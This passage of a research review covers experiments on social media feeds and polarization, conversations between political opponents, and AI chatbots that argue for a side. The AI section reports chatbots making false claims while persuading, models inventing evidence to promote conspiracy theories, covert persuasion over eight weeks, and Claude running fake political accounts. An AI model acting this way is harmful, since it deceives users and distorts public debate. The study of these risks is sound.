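Two of the five versions had statistically significant effects on their own. The first moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up the feed and insulting ones down. The second added news from reputable outlets with varied politics. A third version, which moved constructive posts up without moving insulting ones down, had no clear effect, though the difference between it and the first could be due to chance.

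All five versions pointed towards less polarization. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all five with the same control group. If that group happened to become more hostile than usual, every version would appear to reduce polarization. The team also tested ten main outcomes. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effects, at least one would be significant at the 5 percent level about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The finding is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues got a similar result with a different method.

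### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most of these studies started with people who already used a feed algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 users who had been using the chronological feed, and off for some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic one.

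Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on an index of affective polarization and party loyalty. The estimates were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations, respectively.

Switching the feed algorithm on moved people's political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasized, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back.

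The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with a chronological feed, it showed them more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. People who tried it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Someone who switches the algorithm off after years of use may therefore keep seeing much of what it introduced them to. If the same was true on Facebook, Guess and colleagues could have found no effect from a chronological feed even if the algorithm had influenced people earlier.

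This explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also covers only one platform in one summer.

The effect on opinions appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample is too small to be sure. If that pattern is real, the algorithm moved the two parties' voters further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that views on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

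### The effects side by side

Negative numbers in this table mean less affective polarization. The figures for hostile posts cover only feelings towards the other party, while the other figures in degrees are changes in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties.

| What changed | People and duration | Effect on affective polarization | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Facebook, 2018 | 2,897, 4 weeks | −2.1 degrees, *d* = −0.06 | No |
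| Left Facebook, 2020 | 19,857, 6 weeks | *d* = −0.03 | No |
| Left Instagram, 2020 | 15,585, 6 weeks | *d* = −0.03 | No |
| Offered opposing instead of like-minded news | 17,635, 2 months | −0.6 degrees, *d* = −0.03 | Yes |
| Chronological feed, no reshares or fewer like-minded sources | About 23,000 each on Facebook, 3 months | *d* smaller than 0.03 | No |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | 727, 7 days | −2.1 degrees | Yes |
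| More hostile posts on X | 529, 7 days | +2.5 degrees | Yes |
| Five new rankings on three platforms | 9,386, up to 6 months | −1.5 degrees, *d* = −0.03 | Yes |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206, 7 weeks | *d* = −0.004 | No |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759, 7 weeks | *d* = 0.002 | No |

Bail's experiment is missing because it measured opinions on policy. The studies combined different questions into their indexes, so a *d* of 0.03 can correspond to different numbers of degrees in different studies.

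The significant and non-significant results are more similar in size than they appear in the last column. Leaving Facebook in 2020 and using the new rankings both reduced polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, but only the second effect was statistically significant. Both effects are far below the 0.2 standard deviations that count as small.

### Effects on a whole society

Small effects on individuals can coexist with a large effect on society. Suppose social media makes its users 1 degree colder towards the other party through their own feeds. Suppose it also makes everyone 8 degrees colder, because politicians and television presenters have learned to talk in the way that spreads best online. Ruth then quits Facebook, and Dale stays:

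Dale: 1 + 8 = 9 degrees colder

Ruth: 0 + 8 = 8 degrees colder

An experiment that compares people like Ruth with people like Dale finds a difference of 1 degree, although social media has made Dale 9 degrees colder. The comparison of villages with and without a radio signal has the same weakness.

People who leave a platform can still be affected by it through friends and family. Ruth may no longer see an outrageous post, but her sister can tell her about it at dinner. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that changing a feed algorithm alters how people interact rather than affecting each person in isolation.

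Most of the experiments also lasted only a few weeks or months, while many participants had used social media for over a decade. A person who came to despise the other party over ten years may not soften in six weeks. Feeds also change with use, because each click influences what the algorithm shows next. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that were personalized and rewarded engagement made audiences more polarized.

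Cunningham has tried to estimate how much the three Facebook feed experiments missed. They changed only part of what one person saw, for a short time, while that person's friends and family kept their usual feeds. He thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. If the experiments had found an effect of 0.03, his multipliers would give

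0.03 × 10 = 0.3 and 0.03 × 20 = 0.6

or between about a quarter and just over half of the growth. Cunningham also writes that the results are consistent with social media being responsible for all of it, but that would take a multiplier of nearly 40. He describes his adjustments as rough.

Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would do more good than their experiment did. People who feel less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have less reason to write them. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them.

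The missing effects could also work in the other direction. If a platform hid hostile posts from everyone, the angriest users might move to a rival with fewer rules. If Facebook closed, some of its users might watch more partisan television. With effects like these, the 8 degrees in the example could be zero or even negative.

If a theory relies too heavily on effects that experiments cannot detect, no experimental result can count against it. Mutz made the same complaint about theories of deliberation. Comparisons between countries and age groups can capture some of these wider effects, and they give little support to the idea that social media is the main cause of polarization.

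### What each side can fairly claim

These studies support the claims that the contents of a feed affect how people feel about their political opponents and that X's algorithm changed some users' political opinions in 2023. The Facebook experiments do not rule out that social media contributes to polarization. But none of the studies proves that social media caused most of the rise in hostility. The rise began before social media existed, as Gentzkow points out in *Academic Keynote Matthew Gentzkow*. Cunningham, whose multipliers are among the best arguments for a large effect, still thinks social media probably accounts for less than half of the rise. He notes that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access.

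Several popular remedies for the problems of social media have done little. Chronological feeds and fewer like-minded posts had no detectable effect on affective polarization, and people who quit Facebook knew less about the news. Defenders of the platforms go too far when they conclude that algorithms don't matter, because most of the studies that found no effect tested removing something people had already used for years.

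Less hostile feeds also seem unlikely to ruin the platforms' business. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. But they reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the new feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A company that made the change might therefore lose some goodwill, even if people spent almost as much time on its platform.

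These studies give neither side much evidence about conversation. Nearly all of them measured feelings and opinions, and Democrats can come to feel warmer towards Republicans without talking to any.

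## Experiments with conversation between opponents

Talking with political opponents can warm people's feelings toward them far more than any of the changes to social media feeds did. Ratings on the feeling thermometer rose by an average of 9 degrees after a twelve-minute video call in one experiment, and by about 14 after a weekend of moderated discussion in another. In both experiments, the gain had mostly disappeared when researchers checked months later. The effect also depends heavily on the topic discussed. Experiments that also measured support for democratic rules found almost no improvement in that support.

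### The contact hypothesis

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of an institution or authority. This is the *contact hypothesis*. Ruth and Dale's school committee meets all four conditions, since each has one vote, both want the roof mended, they share the work, and the school backs them.

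Lira Luttges and colleagues describe a review of more than 500 results that supports three explanations for why contact between groups works. People learn about the other group, become less anxious about meeting its members, and begin to empathize with them. Lower anxiety and greater empathy mattered more than knowledge.

Most research on contact between groups concerns ethnic and other minorities, so its findings may not apply to political parties, which people can choose and leave. Few studies have both assigned contact at random and measured its effects months later.

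### Twelve minutes about a perfect day

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, held video calls between Democrats and Republicans who had never met. In their first experiment, everyone talked with an opponent about their idea of a perfect day. Just before the call, the website told a randomly chosen group that their partner felt closer to the other party, while the rest did not know. Since both groups had the same kind of conversation, the difference between them shows the effect of knowing that the stranger is an opponent.

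Among the 478 people who began a call, those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterwards than those who didn't (*d* = 0.34). They were also more likely to think that the other party's supporters respected their own side. They felt no warmer towards their own party's voters, so a good mood alone doesn't explain the result.

A second experiment with 338 people repeated the perfect-day calls, with a similar effect (*d* = 0.41), and added two political topics. Partners who explained what they liked about their own party felt less listened to than the control group, and no warmer towards the other party's voters. Partners who explained what they disliked about the other party felt slightly warmer (*d* = 0.15), but that could be chance. These calls ran about four minutes longer than the others, and people ended them more convinced that Democrats and Republicans should talk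 about politics. In many of the recordings, people agreed with criticisms of their own party.

The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the political topics. Santoro and Broockman also can't tell whether disagreement spoiled the conversation or the questions just reminded people which side they were on. Either way, the topic that worked best involved no deliberation, because people can describe a day at the beach without weighing reasons for or against a collective choice.

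### Talking about what divides people

A British experiment in 2022 matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute anonymous text chats about immigration or income redistribution. The chats were closer to an ordinary political argument, since they had no moderator and both partners could see each other's party and opinion throughout. The control group answered the survey before their chat instead of after it.

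The chats made people more sympathetic to the other party's supporters and more willing to have such discussions, but did not detectably change their opinions. Sympathy grew less when the partners' opinions were further apart, so disagreement about an issue seems to reduce the benefit of talking but may not remove it. Conservatives who were about to discuss immigration softened their stated views before the chat began, so some pairs may have got on well partly because one partner was understating their views.

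Levendusky and Stecula (2021), in *We Need to Talk*, brought 553 people together in person around Philadelphia. In groups of four to six, they read an article and discussed it for about 15 minutes:

- Some mixed groups read that Democrats and Republicans agree on many policies.
- Like-minded groups read that the partisan divide is growing.
- Other mixed groups read that the Jersey Shore is the best place for a summer holiday.

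Levendusky and Stecula report in The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations* that hostility was almost 20 percent lower after mixed groups discussed politics than after mixed groups discussed holidays. Since both kinds of group contained members of both parties, merely sitting with opponents cannot explain the difference. The article participants read may explain part of it, because a separate test found that the choice of article had some effect without any discussion. People who identified strongly with their party hardly changed.

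Levendusky and Stecula found no effect from like-minded discussion. But *Polarizing effect of partisan echo chambers* randomly assigned Labour and Conservative supporters to discuss immigration policy with their own side or in mixed groups, and reports more polarization in the like-minded groups. These two experiments do not settle whether discussion among allies polarizes people, which matters for Mutz's suggestion that people should talk less with allies.

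The tone of a conversation matters as well as its topic. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) found that people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them after a chatbot had argued against their views while accepting other positions and asking questions.

### A weekend in Dallas

The most ambitious test was America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a deliberative poll, which surveys a broadly representative group before and after its members study and discuss the issues. Participants received briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 policy proposals. They discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and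 questioned experts who disagreed with one another. They gave their final opinions in a confidential survey, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

| | Before | After | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating of Republicans | 19.5 | 32.6 | −0.7 |
| Republicans' rating of Democrats | 20.2 | 34.6 | −0.4 |

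The parties had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. On 19 of these, they moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 percent.

These participants spent a weekend discussing their disagreements and still warmed to each other, which is evidence against treating Santoro and Broockman's results as a reason to avoid discussing politics. Fishkin and colleagues credit the event's design, which they say met all four of Allport's conditions. Santoro and Broockman think their own calls may have met only one, equal status. Larry Diamond, one of the organizers, emphasizes empathy. He told Stanford News (2021) that "people began to see one another as human beings" as they learned how a policy would affect others in the room.

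The experiment cannot show which part of the weekend mattered, because participants got moderators, experts, briefing papers and several days together, while the control group got none of these. The 14 degrees are therefore hard to compare with the 9 degrees from the video calls, where the control group also had a pleasant conversation.

Participants who had started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. The ten Republicans with the most extreme answers raised their rating of Democrats from 5 degrees to 29. Ten people are very few, and anyone who starts at 5 has little room to go down, but these figures suggest that people with strong opinions can still be reached. Levendusky and Stecula's strong partisans barely changed, but they had only 15 minutes and no panel of experts.

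### Expecting the worst

Many people would rather not talk politics with their opponents. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Britain Connects Final Report* (2021) says that only around half of Leave and Remain voters in Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership were happy to talk politics with the other side.

Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024), in *Misplaced Divides?*, tested whether this reluctance comes from misjudging how such conversations will go. They first asked 450 Americans to imagine talking with a stranger for ten minutes about a subject such as abortion or gun control. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants expected to rate the experience 6.9 if the stranger agreed with them and 3.4 if the stranger disagreed. In a second experiment, 198 people in Chicago predicted how a conversation would go and then had it. They underestimated how well it would go, especially when they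 disagreed with their partner.

Wald and colleagues give three reasons for the error. People underestimate how much they have in common with someone who disagrees. They overlook how much talking back and forth draws people together. And because they avoid these conversations, they never learn that their forecasts are wrong. According to The Psychologist, people had a less positive experience when they listened to a monologue instead of talking, which gives the second reason some direct support. That may be one reason reading opponents' posts did so little good in the Twitter experiments.

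CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* describes another experiment, in which people enjoyed talking to opponents as much as talking to their own side. As they expected, they learned slightly less from opponents.

Strangers who know that researchers are watching will probably behave better than relatives at the end of a long dinner. The Psychologist adds that daily political arguments with friends or family are not always enjoyable. Someone who dreads talking about immigration with a brother-in-law may know from years of experience that the conversation will be unpleasant.

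### Who takes part

In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 7,756 people completed the opening survey, but only 478, or 6 percent, began a call. Some dropped out for practical reasons, such as having no partner online at the right time, but the result still applies mainly to people willing to make time to talk to a stranger. In the second experiment, people assigned to discuss the other party's flaws were less likely to begin a call than those in the control group.

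Some people are also interested in such conversations outside experiments. Before the 2021 Dutch election, people clicked more than 300,000 times on a link to the chat platform that the British experiment later used. The average visit lasted only three minutes, though, and not everyone found a partner.

Strong partisans may be easier to reach through something they already want to do. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that campaigning can reduce activists' own hostility when it lets them hear voters' perspectives. These activists set out to persuade other people, so they don't have to volunteer for a program meant to make them less hostile.

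All these experiments add a conversation, usually with a stranger, whereas the worry about technology is that people lose conversations they used to have. Adding a conversation may not have the opposite effect of losing one. If Ruth stops talking to her Republican uncle, she loses someone whose reasons she has known for decades, and a twelve-minute call with a Republican from Ohio would do little to replace him.

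### How long the warmth lasts

| Contact | Last check | Was hostility still lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat about the 2020 election | 3 days | Yes |
| Levendusky and Stecula's group discussion | 1 week | Yes |
| Conversation in the experiment CIVICA describes | 3 months | Yes |
| Santoro and Broockman's perfect-day call | 3 months | No |
| America in One Room | 10 months | Mostly not |

Only 35 percent of Levendusky and Stecula's participants answered the one-week survey, and those who had enjoyed the discussion may have been more likely to reply. The two three-month results conflict, and it isn't clear why. Training may help. Santoro and Broockman cite studies in which a short talk with a trained canvasser improved attitudes towards other groups for at least three months. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that warmth also faded after conversations with chatbots that stood in for opponents,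 and most of it disappeared within a week.

Colleagues and neighbours see each other every week, which could renew the effect before it fades, but none of these experiments tested regular contact over months.

America in One Room may also have had a lasting effect on participants' political engagement. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions worth hearing. About 91 percent intended to vote for one of the two main candidates, compared with 86 percent of the control group. This does not support the fear that hearing the other side discourages people from voting.

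Participants were also more likely to favour Joe Biden, by 59.5 percent to 44.6. The weekend probably did not cause most of that difference. The two groups differed from the start in education, race and home ownership, and slightly in their policy views. The researchers' main explanation for the Biden vote is that people's policy views shifted over the weekend, but they estimate that this shift accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points.

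### Democratic rules and compromise

The most serious criticism is that people can come to like their opponents without treating them more fairly in politics. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, none of nine measures reliably improved, including support for bipartisan cooperation in Congress and refusal to vote for a candidate of one's own party who breaks democratic norms.

They suggest that friendly calls didn't affect such choices because warmth towards the other party's voters didn't spread to its politicians. Ruth can grow fond of Dale and still think Republican leaders are dangerous enough to justify bending the rules against them.

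Other experiments had similar results. Text chats shortly after Biden's inauguration reduced hostility but did not increase people's belief that the election had been fair. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had most of their 527 participants argue with a chatbot and the rest write essays. People who defended their own opinion against the chatbot became less hostile to those who disagreed, but no more tolerant. They ended up supporting democratic norms less than people who had defended their own opinion in an essay, although the essay groups were small. These results fit Mutz's finding that the number of opponents people talk to poorly predicts their political tolerance.

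The best evidence on the other side comes from research across nine democracies, where people who strongly disliked their opponents were less tolerant and less willing to compromise, according to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarisation dangerous?*. A large and lasting fall in hostility might therefore do what a brief one cannot. The weekend in Dallas also brought the parties closer on many policies, which should make compromise easier for as long as they stay closer.

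There is even less evidence on cooperation. Levendusky and Stecula's participants said they trusted opponents more after the discussion, but they risked nothing by saying so, and the effect weakened within a week. Researchers could test cooperation more directly by having Democrats and Republicans play a trust game with real money some months after talking.

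## Experiments with AI that argues for a side

A chatbot can act as the opponent in a political conversation, and whoever runs it can instruct it to win the argument. In experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with such a chatbot typically moves people's opinion on a policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the change fades within months, and when a chatbot argued covertly with people during eight weeks of ordinary use, their views hardly moved. Researchers have also found that false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, which may matter more for deliberation than the size of the effect.

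### Candidates in three countries

Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages about the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot was instructed to stay polite, use facts and adapt to the participant's stated preferences. A conversation raised support for the candidate by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The effect was largest among people who had opposed the candidate, and arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality.

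The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked less. In the experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about the measure than about Trump.

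Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing that figure with the chatbot's effect exaggerates the chatbot's advantage, because a voter who moves from 20 to 23 on the scale still votes the same way. The participants also paid more attention than most people give an advertisement. They had agreed to read and answer the messages, and they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

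The researchers told all the chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

### Facts, sound and unsound

The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*. It covers 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The average effect was 9.4 points, measured as the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

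In Britain, conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of only about 3 or 4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one, but a smaller experiment could easily miss a difference of that size.

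Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points, although many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring its case to each listener, as Kokotajlo's imagined system does. Building a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of *post-training*, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

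Hackenburg and colleagues also used about 56,000 conversations to train a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This is a small-scale version of the method that Barnes estimated would need 30 million conversations. Picking replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A group without much money could therefore have a persuasive model. For models that were already strong, the method added less than a point.

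The instruction to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values had smaller effects. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when models tried to supply more of them. With the instruction to use facts, 62 percent of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimate what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings:

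| | Average setting | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The false claims may have appeared because a model that has to produce 22 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones. If so, developers could make persuasive models more accurate without making them less persuasive, though these results give no reason to think a campaign would insist on it.

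### Champion debaters and real petitions

Newer models have since proved more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched British participants with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

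| Who argued | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 12.9 points |

The AI models beat the human debaters by writing more, and faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the two sides tied. The models' advantage might disappear in a spoken debate, where they couldn't deliver 300 words almost at once. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

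AI persuasion can also change what people do. In the last of these experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3 percent of the bonus.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with an AI model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Facts about the issue did much to change opinions, but they were the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. The added signatures came mainly from people who already supported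 the petition, while the models changed opinions mainly among people who did not.

A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilize its supporters without giving anyone a new reason to agree with it. Mutz found something similar in ordinary conversation, where talking with political allies, but not opponents, is associated with voting. Signing takes only a minute and costs nothing, however, so the results on signatures may not extend to voting or protesting.

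### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The first widely noticed result on AI argument was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 conspiracy believers to describe a theory and what supported it, and GPT-4 Turbo then replied to those points. Belief fell by 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The study tested whether believers had just never heard evidence that answered their own reasons. Influential theories had held that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

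Old conspiracy theories are easier to answer because people have spent years collecting evidence against them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test within days of two attacks: the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in conspiracy theories about the attacks fell by about 7 points more among people who discussed them with the AI than among people who chatted about something else. The drop was also about 6 points larger than among people who read a list of the known facts, so the conversation itself seems to have helped.

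In the Trump case almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the model relied less on evidence and more on asking what would count as evidence and urging people to wait for it. That is closer to deliberation than reciting facts is. The lasting benefits were uncertain. Two months later, participants who had talked with the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But talking about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on what people believed about a shooting at a Michigan church soon afterwards. Those conversations also didn't reduce support for political violence, which was already low.

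AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. These are the changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
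| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the truth had no advantage unless the model was instructed to be truthful. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. Some of the remaining 4.6 points came from true facts selected in a misleading way. Fact-checkers who test one claim at a time would have trouble catching this.

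Two findings are more hopeful. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, the correction came immediately, and from researchers who admitted the deception, which a real propagandist would not do. In a further experiment with newer models, people who had heard the case against a theory became much more willing to post against it. People who had heard the case for it became only a little more willing, if at all, to post in its favour, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. The posts were mock-ups, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

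When those newer models were allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether a chatbot will mislead people on request therefore depends largely on its developer's decisions.

### How much is left months later

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. Other experiments show a similar decline in the effect over time.

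| Experiment | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect was left |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues, college fees | 5 weeks | Nearly 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 5 to 10 months | 14%, or 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect by the last of these checks, so the effects of AI arguments do not seem to fade any faster than those of human ones. Participants who had talked with the AI donated more at first, but when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the AI group gave no more than anyone else.

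A campaign would therefore need to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes closest to testing Barnes's idea that AI could persuade people by spending months with them. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, this had little effect on users' political views.

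The result casts serious doubt on the idea that a slanted assistant would gradually convert its users. One likely reason is that most of what people ask an assistant has nothing to do with economic policy, so it has few chances to argue for its side. A chatbot that kept raising politics would have more chances, but its users might notice. Eight weeks with a useful tool also falls far short of Barnes's scenario, in which people have grown attached to an AI companion.

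### Who would choose to argue with a machine?

Most of the experiments paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues instead advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms to test how hard it is to get voters to talk to one. Even when they offered a dollar for a conversation, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (less than 1 percent) sent the chatbot two or more messages.

They then compared the cost of persuading one person with a chatbot and with a video advertisement on YouTube. Showing the video once costs about $0.05. A conversation costs $3.68, including the advertising needed to find someone willing to have it:

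Video: $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per person persuaded

Chatbot: $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per person persuaded

The second number in each line is the assumed chance that one exposure changes someone's mind for at least a few weeks. For the chatbot, it is the full 5 points from the experiment. For the video, which had worked about as well in the experiment, the researchers assumed that only 1 percent of the effect would survive outside it. But the typical expert they consulted expected 14 percent to survive. With that figure, the video would cost only about $7 per person persuaded:

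$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

The claim that chatbots are cheaper therefore depends on an assumption that heavily favours chatbots. The prices date from early 2025. Better models may make each conversation worth more, but someone would still have to find people willing to talk to them.

Some people choose to ask chatbots about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites estimates that 8 to 40 percent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is worded. Sixty-five percent say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which appear without being requested. The centre had 160 ChatGPT users ask about Senate races just before the 2026 midterms, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. AI that argued for a side could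 therefore already reach many people, but at least one of the main chatbots rarely does so openly.

### Many automated voices at once

A propagandist could use AI accounts to join conversations people are already having, rather than wait for people to start one with a chatbot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

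They emphasize the danger of false consensus most. Suppose 30 people in Ruth and Dale's town discuss online whether to close a school, and 12 of them favour it. If someone adds 40 fake residents who all favour closing it, support appears to rise from 40 percent to 74 percent (52 of 70). None of the fake residents has to make a good argument. Real residents may change their minds because they think their neighbours have, or keep quiet, as Gibson's respondents did.

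Schroeder and colleagues also predict that swarms will tell different communities different stories to keep them from agreeing, and will harass critics until they leave public life. Fake posts could end up in the text used to train later AI models. They say these things may happen, depending on how platforms and governments respond.

There is much less evidence of swarms in real campaigns. The paper gives two examples, but neither meets its own definition of a swarm. The first is the use of deepfakes, or faked recordings, in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The second is a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them.

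In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by doing so. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly also use AI to exchange text messages with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' paper on expert persuaders. Companies can report only the operations they catch, so the most skilful ones may be missing from their reports.

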